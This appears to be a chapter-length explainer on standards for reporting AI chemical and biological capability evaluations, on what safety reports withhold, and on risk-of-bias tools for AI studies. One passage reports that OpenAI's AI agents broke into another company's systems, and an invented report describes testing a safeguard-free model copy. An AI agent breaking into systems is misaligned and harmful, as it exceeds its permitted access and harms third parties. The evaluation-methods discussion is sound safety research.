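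In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three members of the STREAM team, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, and all three analysts then settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment.

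Reed and colleagues compared the reports on 23 criteria, presumably because the standard's total of 28 includes alternatives that rarely apply to the same test. At least one report fully met eight of these and another eight were partly met somewhere. No single test came close to that combined record:

| Report | Best-reported test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
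| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Including both would have improved each company's report.

Seven criteria went unmet in every report. None included a sample question, a full description of elicitation or a clear account of which results would have changed the conclusion about risk. Security concerns may explain some of these gaps, but a developer can redact the sensitive parts of a question. Anthropic used a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. A test that short is also imprecise. If a model answered 20 of the 33 correctly,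 the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 75%.

The o3 report shows how much the format of a test can matter. OpenAI disclosed that it used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format probably masked an improvement. OpenAI can't be blamed for not using SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after its report, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models.

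Reed and colleagues also added published human scores to Google's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which Google's comparison with its own earlier models had not shown. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so the comparison on that test favors the model, as the team discloses under the chart.

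The team assessed the reports against its own standard, which could have biased the scores, although it published its reasons for each one. Three reports from one spring are also weak evidence about the industry, and other developers disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one company's entry as having "minimal details" and no quantitative results.

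No comparable audit of 2026 model reports seems to have appeared. The closest evidence is *Evaluation Cards*, which covers evaluation reports in general. It collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found systematic gaps in reporting, but it did not score safety reports against a standard like STREAM.

### Rewriting a vague result

Suppose a company publishes this passage about an invented model:

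> We evaluated Model K on a biological troubleshooting benchmark using appropriate elicitation. It performed well below expert level, and we conclude that it remains below our High threshold.

The test is multiple choice and has a human baseline, so the six criteria on grading and the two on missing baselines don't apply. A version written to meet the other 20 might read:

> Our High threshold concerns a small group with undergraduate biology training and a modest budget that tries to produce a known virus. Such a group would often need expert help when experiments fail, so we tested whether Model K can troubleshoot laboratory problems. The test measures written advice and can't show whether novices could carry it out. Six virologists with PhDs at an outside contractor wrote 214 questions, two others checked the answers, and we used the 200 on which they agreed. Each question has five options,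 any number of which may be correct, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the right ones, so guessing would score about 3%. One question, which is easier than most and which we chose because it contains nothing sensitive, describes a cell culture that turned yellow and cloudy overnight and asks which explanations fit. Model K correctly chose bacterial contamination but also chose a cold incubator, so it scored zero. We tested the released version with all safeguards on, and a copy that we had retrained to answer every request, with content filters off. The two scored within a point of each other on a harmless biology test. We tried no jailbreaks, because the copy refused nothing. In our strongest set-up, the copy had literature search, a coding tool and up to 50,000 tokens per question. Four researchers spent three weeks on this set-up and chose the prompt from 12 candidates, using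 40 separate questions. The appendix gives the prompts and sampling settings. The released version refused 122 questions and scored 9% (95% confidence interval 5% to 13%). The copy scored 24% (18% to 30%) with a plain prompt and no tools, and 31% (25% to 37%) in the strongest set-up. These scores are averages of ten full runs, to show typical performance, and the highest single run scored 35%. Twenty virologists and microbiologists with PhDs, recruited through two universities, averaged 52% (45% to 59%). Each answered 50 random questions from the test, with five hours and internet access but no AI. We paid them $150 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores, and they spent about five minutes on each question. On 2 March, before testing, we told the UK AI Security Institute that we would rule out expert-level troubleshooting only if the whole confidence interval in the strongest set-up fell below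 40%, which it did. This test was our main evidence, and the uplift study on page 31 supported it, so we place Model K below High and will release it with our standard filters. An upper limit of 40% or more, or a clear benefit to novices in the uplift study, would have placed it at High. We expect better tools to add 5 to 8 points within six months, which would break our condition, and our next model will probably reach High in early 2027. The safety team had nine working days to consider the results before the release decision. Two of its seven members thought the 40% limit too high. We kept it, but will retest after three months instead of six.

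Both versions reach the same conclusion, but the longer one shows that the company's margin was small and might last less than six months. It also separates the 9% figure for the product from the 31% figure, which describes what a determined misuser might get. Publishing only the 9% figure would have made the company look much safer.

Readers can now also disagree with the company. The 40% limit comes from comparing the model with experts, but the threat concerns novices, who might benefit from an adviser that is right 31% of the time. STREAM does not determine whether 40% was a sensible limit.

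### Other proposals

Several other groups have proposed guidelines for the same or related evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum based *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member companies. In 2025 Patricia Paskov and colleagues at the research institute RAND published recommendations, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* summarises. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for evaluators to write before testing. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* covers the protections around a model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes the minimum that evaluators of any kind should share.

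| Proposal | What developers or evaluators would do |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Consult subject experts; test the model and the finished product; vary the prompts; test ordinary and malicious use; publish part of the test and hide the rest |
| RAND | Preregister the analysis; state the prompting methods and computing budget; provide scores for comparison |
| Carro and colleagues | Register the goals, methods and analysis plan before testing, and explain any departures in the final report |
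| GovAI | Report how well safeguards work on shared benchmarks, how easily people can bypass them, and whether they are adequate for each way of accessing the model |
| ISED | State the purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and limits, and the evaluator's ties to the developer |

The Frontier Model Forum list soundly advises comparing a model's help with what a web search already provides. But it is the easiest to satisfy, because a company can say that it "accounted for prompt sensitivity" without publishing a prompt or a number. ISED is more specific and recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation.

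STREAM's criteria apply to what developers publish about each test, so a developer could leave out a test with embarrassing results. The criteria require developers to mention other important evidence, but only the developer knows what it left out. Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards from the largest developers give little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks, whether they ran others that they didn't report, or whether the test questions overlapped with the training data.

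Carro and colleagues propose PREP-Eval, a six-phase process in which evaluators register their plans before collecting data. In the first three phases, evaluators set their goals, choose and justify their methods, specify the analysis and write a project plan. They then register all of this publicly, or with a trusted body if the details are sensitive. The other phases cover data collection, analysis and conclusions, and evaluators end by adding the final report to the registration. Evaluators may make changes along the way as long as they document them. Carro and colleagues also argue that outside feedback on a plan discourages companies from registering a test they have already run, because a reviewer might ask for changes that the companies could no longer make.

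The protocol suits small teams as well as frontier developers, but little practical evidence supports it so far. Five of its six worked examples apply it retrospectively to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical.

GovAI addresses whether safeguards are good enough once a model crosses a threshold. It would have developers report false alarms as well as successes, since a filter can obstruct researchers. If 10 of every 100,000 biology requests are malicious, a filter that blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest would stop nine malicious requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. GovAI therefore recommends special access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions for them. It also recommends stricter safeguards as models become more useful for biological work, even within one risk category.

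Government guidance has begun with simpler tests. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of similar bodies, also covers automated evaluations. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, and a release decision may depend on all three.

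### Whether it is too early for a standard

The main argument for waiting to set a reporting standard is that nobody yet knows how best to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on, and a standard could entrench current practices. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges this risk in its own format, which reflects a literature that overrepresents English-language work and the largest models. CONSORT-AI, another early standard, was a poor fit for therapy chatbots a few years later.

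STREAM's defenders can reply that it lets developers change their tests, as long as they describe them. They also argue that an immature field benefits most from detailed reports, since researchers can't fix a method they can't see. This is convincing for basic facts such as the model version, the number of questions and the prompt, which readers need whatever the test. It is a weaker defense of STREAM's focus on benchmarks. If models already score near the maximum on most public biology tests, as Epoch AI reports, a perfectly reported score adds little, and standards for red-teaming and uplift studies are more urgent.

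Companies may also write their reports to score well on the checklist. ISED warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The STREAM team tried to prevent gaming by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether somebody independently reviewed the answer key. The team says a high score for transparency is not a high score for safety, but a company could still advertise it as one.

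Developers also object that safety teams often work to tight commercial deadlines and that every criterion adds to their paperwork. STREAM supplies a template and reports, based on its own sample answers, that many criteria take only a few sentences. That is probably true if the company has already done the work. A company that has never compared its AI grader with human experts would need much longer to do so, but it can still get full marks on that criterion by briefly explaining why it made no comparison.

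The hardest requirement is for developers to state in advance what evidence would change their conclusions. Some developers weigh all their evidence together and doubt that they can reduce this judgment to a rule. Reed and colleagues accept that such judgments are harder to register, and suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk and revise it as they learn more. Even a list that can be revised is useful, because outsiders can see when a developer moved the threshold and ask why.

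## Deciding what to withhold from a safety report

Reporting guidelines ask for enough detail that another team could repeat the study. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that would mean publishing the questions, the model's best answers and the prompts that produced them. Some of this could help someone cause harm. An *information hazard* is a risk from true information reaching people who could misuse it. A report can also create an *attention hazard* by interesting people in a threat they had not considered, even if it contains no instructions.

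Publishing the questions can also ruin the test, because they may end up in the next model's training data. Suppose the successor to Model K, the invented model that scored 31% on 200 biology questions, is no better at biology but has memorised 50 of the questions. It would score about 48%, and the company would wrongly conclude that it had become more dangerous. It would be worse to wrongly conclude that a model had become safer, which could happen if a developer trains it to refuse the published questions. Its score would fall even if it still answered similar ones.

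### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts the contents of a report on biological tests by who should see them. The tiers draw on expert discussions and reflect the early thinking of the Forum's member companies.

| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question and scientific field; outline of the methods; participants' expertise; *models tested*; *example tasks*; *method of analysis*; *main findings*; full methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
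| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | *Full threat models*; detailed methods; *detailed interpretation of results*; *how the testers enhanced the model* |
| 3 | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, sometimes including government agencies | *Specific weaknesses of the model*; training data; private datasets |

Items in italics can change tier depending on the result. Naming the tested model is harmless if it did badly, but if the testers found an unfixed weakness, a criminal could learn from the name which model to use. The Forum still favours naming a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the company may publish little more than the model's overall risk level. Some experts wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous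 capability, because the details are then less hazardous and outsiders need them to check the claim.

Flexibility about what to withhold is reasonable, but it lets a company choose what to disclose after seeing its results. The company could reduce this problem by writing down, before testing, which results would change whether it discloses an item.

The Forum also supports secrecy to protect commercial information. It places training data in the private tier partly because the data could be misused and partly because it is proprietary. If a report says only "withheld as sensitive", readers can't tell which reason applies.

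Experts disagree most about how much to publish on elicitation. Many of those the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish how they enhanced a model for testing, but too few agreed for the Forum to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. STREAM calls for example prompts where possible, such as those in Model K's public appendix, and these would go beyond the Forum's public tier.

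The Forum also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or sharing them only within trusted networks. Taken literally, this would have removed much of the public report on the 153 laboratory novices, which the Forum helped fund. In practice, its members may apply the tiers less strictly than the table suggests.

### How to leave details out and still comply with STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* makes an exception for a sensitive detail only if the model report confirms that the developer gave that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. The independent party must also supply a statement about the detail.

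The developer can black out major parts of the sample question as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. To get full marks, it must also say whether the question is typical. In STREAM's invented example, the question asks for a laboratory protocol. The developer has removed the pathogen's name and the procedures, but the answer shows roughly how many words are missing. A note puts the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

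Developers can also leave out methods of bypassing a model's safeguards if at least one third party has those methods. When readers can't judge the quality of the elicitation without sensitive details, the third party should vouch for it.

STREAM does not specify how much checking the third party must do. The third party could say only that it received the omitted prompts, but that gives readers little reason to trust the result unless it also says it ran them and got the same score.

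### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

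The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board had never recommended such cuts before and had no power to impose them.

The editors of *Science* replied that their decision would depend heavily on whether the government could get the missing details to scientists who needed them. Laboratories that monitor bird flu, for example, would want to know which changes in the virus to look for. Nobody set up a system for sharing the details in time. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than quickly publishing partial ones.

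Both teams then revised their papers. Fouchier's new version made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, which many people had not understood from earlier accounts. In March the board recommended publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence.

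The majority concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and could help public health. The minority still thought Fouchier's paper was too risky. One critic on the board, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result. The government decided to look for such hazards earlier, and in March it told its agencies to review whether the research they funded could be misused.

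The episode suggests that a "trusted network" for sharing redacted details has to be working before a company relies on it. A promise to share may not be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to tell governments about critical capabilities while keeping discretion over what it tells them.

The comparison is weaker on incentives. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and outsiders asked them to withhold information. An AI company usually makes that decision itself and may benefit from keeping quiet. The biosecurity board had also read both papers in full, so neither team could have used secrecy to hide a bad experiment from it.

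### When a hazard claim hides a weak study

A company can almost always publish the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the refusal rate and the confidence interval without helping a terrorist, so readers should be suspicious when it withholds them for security reasons. For example, a model report might say only that the model "performed poorly on a test that we cannot describe for security reasons".

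The simplest remedy is to state what the report leaves out and why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity", and proposes that a committee decide each case. Its members would record who might misuse the material, how much harm could follow, whether redaction or restricted access would be enough, how much to release and when to reconsider. They would sign a public log entry by name, and outsiders could appeal to a new committee.

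Outsiders could see from the log that a company withholds far more than its rivals or has ignored its own review date, but not whether its stated reasons are true. The lead researcher would also sit on the committee. Companies could sometimes replace the outside subject expert with their own safety team, although important safety claims would still need a named outside reviewer. Navaie tested whether people could score papers against the wider proposal but did not test the committee.

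A reviewer with full access can check things a log doesn't show, and the check can be short. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of a test's 200 questions, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The reviewer has to choose the 30, because a company could otherwise hand over its best questions.

In practice, outside evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers, with limited technical information and days instead of weeks to work, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer's statement of support should therefore describe what they saw, how long they had and what they did.

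Some evaluators have begun working inside the companies. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators on such visits keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

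That last rule is especially useful because readers learn whether the missing parts matter without seeing them. The limits on redaction are harder to enforce. A similar proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lets companies redact "commercially sensitive" information, which could cover almost anything embarrassing to them.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep reviewers out, because a court might order the disclosure of documents they have shared. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argued that without liability protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risks.

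Delayed release works best for dangers that a company can fix. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a model's weakness more widely once the company has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A company that knows its full report will appear in a year has a reason to write it honestly. But the delay doesn't help people who must decide now whether to trust the model. It also can't make instructions for a weapon safe to publish. And if people have already downloaded a model's weights, the company can't patch their copies.

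A company can also publish a dummy question, written to the same specification as the real ones but about something harmless. Readers learn the format and rough difficulty, and the real test stays secret. But the dummy may be much easier or better written than the real questions. To guard against this, the company could write 20 dummies and report the model's score on them. If Model K answered 31% of the real questions correctly but 18 of the 20 dummies, readers would know that the dummies were misleading. Even well-matched dummies can't reveal mistakes in the real answer key, so they can't replace a reviewer.

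For Model K, a good note on omissions might read:

> We have withheld 199 of the 200 questions because some describe hazardous work and because future models could train on them. An independent biosecurity institute had access to all 200 for three weeks. It checked the answers to 30 questions that it chose at random and found one error, which we corrected. It also reran the test with our prompts and got a score within two points of ours. It agrees that the withheld questions do not change our conclusion. We will reconsider publication in March 2028.

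### Sorting ten items

The table sorts ten items that a company might include in a report like Model K's. "Share" means giving the item to trusted networks, and "withhold" means limiting it to the developer, its evaluators and any government body that needs it.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions, format and scoring rule | Publish | Readers need them to judge the test, and they reveal nothing about a weapon |
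| Model version, test dates and active safeguards | Publish | Readers need to know whether the result applies to the product; delay the name only if it would expose an unfixed weakness in an unreleased model |
| Scores, confidence intervals and human comparison | Publish | They are the main evidence for the safety claim; give only the risk level if the details would confirm a new threat |
| Disagreements within the safety team | Publish | They may embarrass the company, but a summary can leave out anything hazardous |
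| Time, computing budget and types of tools used in elicitation | Publish | They show how hard the team tried without giving an attacker a method |
| Exact prompts and software that raised the score | Share | Other evaluators need them to repeat the test, but they could help someone misuse the model |
| Full threat model | Share | Specialists can check whether the test fits the threat; the public report can name the type of attacker and the capability |
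| Step-by-step protocol of an uplift study | Share | It may show which parts of a dangerous process are hardest; publish it if the tasks are harmless and reveal little |
| Private questions and answer key | Withhold | They may contain hazardous knowledge, and a leak would spoil the test; publish a redacted or dummy question |
| A working way round the safeguards | Withhold | Anyone could use it at once; share it more widely after a fix |

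The prompts are the hardest part to decide on. An instruction to search the literature and check each answer gives an attacker almost no help, so the company could publish it. A set-up that took four researchers three weeks to develop might save an attacker the same three weeks. The company could publish the simple prompt and both scores, 24% with the simple prompt and 31% with the stronger set-up, and share the stronger set-up privately.

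## Judging the risk of bias in a study of AI performance

A company can disclose how it ran a study, as STARD-AI requires, and still publish a wrong figure. Suppose the pneumonia model misses 20 of 100 people who have the disease, so its true sensitivity is 80%. The specialists who decide which people have pneumonia can see the model's results. They are unsure about ten of the people it missed, see that the model cleared them, and record them as healthy. The company now counts 90 people with pneumonia, of whom the model found 80, and reports a sensitivity of 89%.

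Reviewers use appraisal tools to turn such details into a judgement. A tool divides a study into *domains*, such as the participants or the analysis. Each domain has a few *signalling questions*, worded so that "yes" suggests a low risk of bias. One question in PROBAST+AI is whether the people who assessed the outcome did so without knowing the model's input data. Reviewers answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". They then judge the domain to be at low, high or unclear risk of bias and give their reasons.

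One "no" answer doesn't have to mean a high risk of bias. If the outcome is death within 30 days, assessors who know the model's prediction are very unlikely to misjudge the outcome, so reviewers could reasonably still rate the risk as low. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) leaves such decisions to the reviewers' judgement.

Reviewers rate *applicability* separately from risk of bias, because an unbiased study may not address the question they are reviewing. For example, an accurate result from intensive care is of little use to a family doctor. Bias also differs from imprecision, which is chance error in either direction that usually shrinks as a study gets larger. Bias pushes the result in one direction, and adding patients doesn't remove it.

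### PROBAST+AI

PROBAST+AI covers medical prediction models that use regression or AI. It has 34 signalling questions, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The 2019 version it replaces had 20.

| Domain | Development | Evaluation | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | 3 | 3 | Suitable data and study design; whether the exclusions left a representative group |
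| Predictors | 4 | 4 | Whether researchers measured and prepared the inputs in the same way for everyone, without knowing the outcome; whether doctors would have those inputs when they use the model |
| Outcome | 4 | 4 | Whether the definition was suitable and the same for everyone; whether assessors knew the inputs; the time between inputs and outcome |
| Analysis | 5 | 7 | Both: sample size, missing data and corrections for rare outcomes. Development: handling of inputs, overfitting. Evaluation: testing only on the training data, leakage, suitable measures |

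Moons and colleagues separate development from evaluation because a model, much like a drug, is built once but can be tested many times. They assess quality for development and risk of bias only for evaluation, where an estimate can differ from the model's true performance. A sound test of a badly built model can have a low risk of bias, and it will correctly show that the model is poor. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model therefore needs the evaluation part most.

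One evaluation question is whether researchers who adjusted their data to make a rare disease more common then tested the model on unadjusted data. If they didn't, they could miss that its risk scores are far too high for the clinic, as the pneumonia model's were. Another question is whether they used suitable measures, such as calibration. Reviewers can therefore mark a study down for omitting calibration, even though TRIPOD+AI allows the omission.

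The tool leaves room for discretion. Reviewers who rate the analysis as high risk because nobody tested the model on outside data may still rate the study as low risk overall if the researchers had a large dataset, validated the model internally and did well in the other domains. This is sensible, since a large internal test can be sound, but two reviewers could easily disagree about how large the dataset must be.

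### QUADAS-3 and RoB 2

*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) revised QUADAS-2, a tool that reviewers had used since 2011 for studies of diagnostic accuracy. In an earlier conference abstract, also called *QUADAS-3*, Rutjes (2025) reported that QUADAS-2 had more than 12,000 citations.

Reviewers now begin by describing the *ideal test accuracy trial* for their question, the study they would want if cost and ethics didn't limit them. For the pneumonia model, every adult who came to an emergency department with a cough might have an X-ray and, within hours, a CT scan. The current version of the model would read the X-rays, and specialists would interpret the CT scans without seeing the model's results. The analysis would include everyone, even people whose X-rays the model couldn't read. Reviewers can then look for ways a real study falls short of this.

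Reviewers using QUADAS-3 also judge each accuracy estimate instead of the whole study. Suppose a paper gives the model's sensitivity at two hospitals, and the specialists could see its outputs at only one of them. Under QUADAS-2 both figures shared one rating, but under QUADAS-3 the figure from the hospital where specialists couldn't see the outputs can get a better rating. According to the University of Bristol's page about the tool, reviewers define the question and the ideal trial once per review, draw a flow diagram and choose the estimates once per study, and repeat the ratings for each estimate.

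The four domains are now participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. The analysis domain replaces "flow and timing", which covered the delay between the test and the reference standard, whether all patients had the same reference standard, and whether the results left out any patients.

Reviewers judging a claim that a model "matches doctors" also need QUADAS-C, an extension for comparing tests. Its questions cover whether patients received both tests or were randomly assigned to one, and whether people interpreted each test without knowing the other's result. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the QUADAS team recommends using QUADAS-C alongside QUADAS-3.

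For randomised trials, reviewers usually use RoB 2, Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. Its five domains are randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In METR's second trial, the tasks that programmers abandoned when they had to work without AI would count as missing outcome data. RoB 2 would not cover the tasks they never submitted, because those tasks were never in the trial and the tool does not rate applicability. Yet METR considered programmers' reluctance to work without AI the trial's main problem.

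### Whether QUADAS-AI exists

No finished version of QUADAS-AI seems to have appeared by October 2026. Its developers announced it in 2021, and in their protocol, *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024), they promised it by the end of 2024. Kachmar and colleagues searched PubMed on 30 September 2026 and found no final statement, and the University of Bristol's *Relevant publications*, a list kept by the QUADAS team, does not include it. The developers planned to build on QUADAS-3 if a draft became available, which may explain some of the delay.

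Several published reviews nevertheless report using QUADAS-AI. *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma* describes a tool with five domains. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* describes one with four and calls it "consensus-based". *Detection and Management of Geographic Atrophy Secondary to Age-Related Macular Degeneration* acknowledges that QUADAS-AI had no complete set of items and uses nine questions that the review team compiled from examples and other papers. A "low risk" rating under QUADAS-AI therefore means little unless the review lists the questions it used.

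*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* used QUADAS-2 but warned that it might miss overfitting and data leakage. Until an AI version of QUADAS-2 appears, reviewers can apply a QUADAS tool and PROBAST+AI side by side, as *Magnetic resonance imaging-based artificial intelligence in identifying imaging phenotypes* did. That review rated a study's index test as low risk only if the study's researchers had fixed their decision rule without access to the test data.

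### How reviewers use the tools

Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, examined systematic reviews of diagnostic AI published up to December 2020. They report 50 reviews in the abstract but 48 in the results section. Of these, 36 appraised the quality of the studies they included, and 27 used QUADAS-2. Eight reviews adapted an existing tool.

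The reviews that used QUADAS-2 rated 423 studies:

| Domain | High or unclear risk of bias |
|---|---|
| Patient selection | 57.5% |
| Flow and timing | 37.1% |
| Reference standard | 28.6% |
| Index test | 26.0% |

For patient selection, reviewers rated 113 studies at high risk and lacked the information to judge about 130 more. Better reporting would help reviewers judge the second group, although some of those studies would turn out to be biased. The ratings also depend on how strict each review team is. One team reviewing AI that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays rated 32 of 33 studies at high risk because those studies took the correct diagnosis from people reading the same X-rays instead of from a sputum culture.

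Kachmar and colleagues found similar variation in dentistry. One review of AI that detects tooth decay rated 11 of 42 studies at low risk in every QUADAS-2 domain, while another, with a modified tool, rated 19 of 23 at low risk. The two reviews covered different studies, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the raters.

To limit such differences, Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias* (2022) recommends that at least two people rate each study in parallel and settle disagreements by a set procedure. Raw agreement can make a tool seem more reliable than it is. Two raters who each call 80% of studies high risk, but assign the ratings at random, will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). *Piloting QUADAS-3* reports that the tool's developers tried it out on five papers, at a workshop, in interviews and in five reviews. Users' feedback was generally positive, but this doesn't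 show that two users would reach the same judgement.

Language models could serve as an inexpensive second rater. In *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025), ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each answered the tool's 11 signalling questions about ten papers. On average, they answered about 73% of the questions correctly, with an answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. If mistakes were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all 11 questions right for about 3% of papers. Some models mixed up who was blinded to what, accepted a test as accurate because doctors use it widely, or treated the exclusion of poor-quality images as acceptable.

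The test was small, and all four models are now old. Two of the researchers decided the right answers by consensus, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Newer models may well do better, but this study does not justify letting a model rate papers unsupervised.

### Appraising an invented study

Suppose a team tests a chatbot on 200 exam-style cases of cough from a public website, half of which describe pneumonia. The team tries 12 prompts on these cases and keeps the best. Two team members decide whether each reply counts as a correct diagnosis, knowing which replies came from the chatbot and which from a group of GPs. The chatbot gets 176 cases right (88%) and the GPs 160 (80%). The paper describes all of this but gives no model version or date.

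The next table applies the domains of QUADAS-3, for reviewers who want to know how well the chatbot would recognise pneumonia in a clinic.

| Domain | What the team did | Risk of bias | Effect on the score | Applicability concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Used exam cases, half with pneumonia and half without | High | Up | High: written cases, not patients |
| Index test | Chose the prompt on the test cases; knew whose replies it was grading | High | Up | Unclear: no version or date |
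| Target condition | Took the examiners' diagnosis as the right answer | Low | None expected | Low |
| Analysis | Counted all 200 cases, which anyone could find online | Unclear | Up, if the model had seen them | Not rated |

Examiners write cases that point to one answer, so pneumonia is easier to recognise in them than in a patient who forgets to mention her fever. The answer key is probably correct, though, because the examiners chose each diagnosis before writing the symptoms.

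Picking the best of 12 prompts inflates the score, just as picking the best of several model variants does. If all 12 prompts had a true accuracy of 80%, the top score would be about 4.6 points too high with independent errors, or about 3.3 points too high with errors that had a correlation of 0.5.

The graders' knowledge matters for vague replies, such as "this could be a chest infection". If a neutral grader would accept 15 of the chatbot's vague replies and the authors accept 20, the score rises by 2.5 points. Authors who hoped the chatbot would fail could lower it instead. If the chatbot had memorized 25 of the cases and would otherwise have got 80% of them right, it would gain another five correct answers, or 2.5 points.

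Together these guesses come to about eight points, which is the chatbot's entire lead over the GPs. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's score, about 83% to 92%, covers only chance, so it doesn't account for these distortions. The tools don't include a calculation like this one, so readers have to work out how large a distortion might be from reviewers' ratings of how likely it is.

The missing date doesn't change the score, but without it reviewers can't check whether the model might have trained on the cases. The overall risk of bias is high. The team could have avoided much of this risk with little extra work by choosing the prompt on 40 cases, testing it on the other 160, and putting all the replies into the same format before grading them blind.

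### What the tools miss in general benchmarks

PROBAST+AI and QUADAS-3 are for medical studies. Reviewers could use their domains to assess a benchmark in mathematics or law, but would have to add questions about three common problems.

PROBAST+AI's question about leakage applies only when researchers have split one dataset into training and test data. An evaluator who tests a commercial chatbot does not make such a split, so a reviewer could answer "not applicable" even if the developer had trained the model on every test question. This *test-set contamination* usually raises scores. Kachmar and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no solution for contamination when developers don't disclose their training data. It also has none for changes that a company makes to a model after release. Evaluators can roughly measure contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty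 and comparing scores. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 81% on the new ones, memorization may explain much of the gap.

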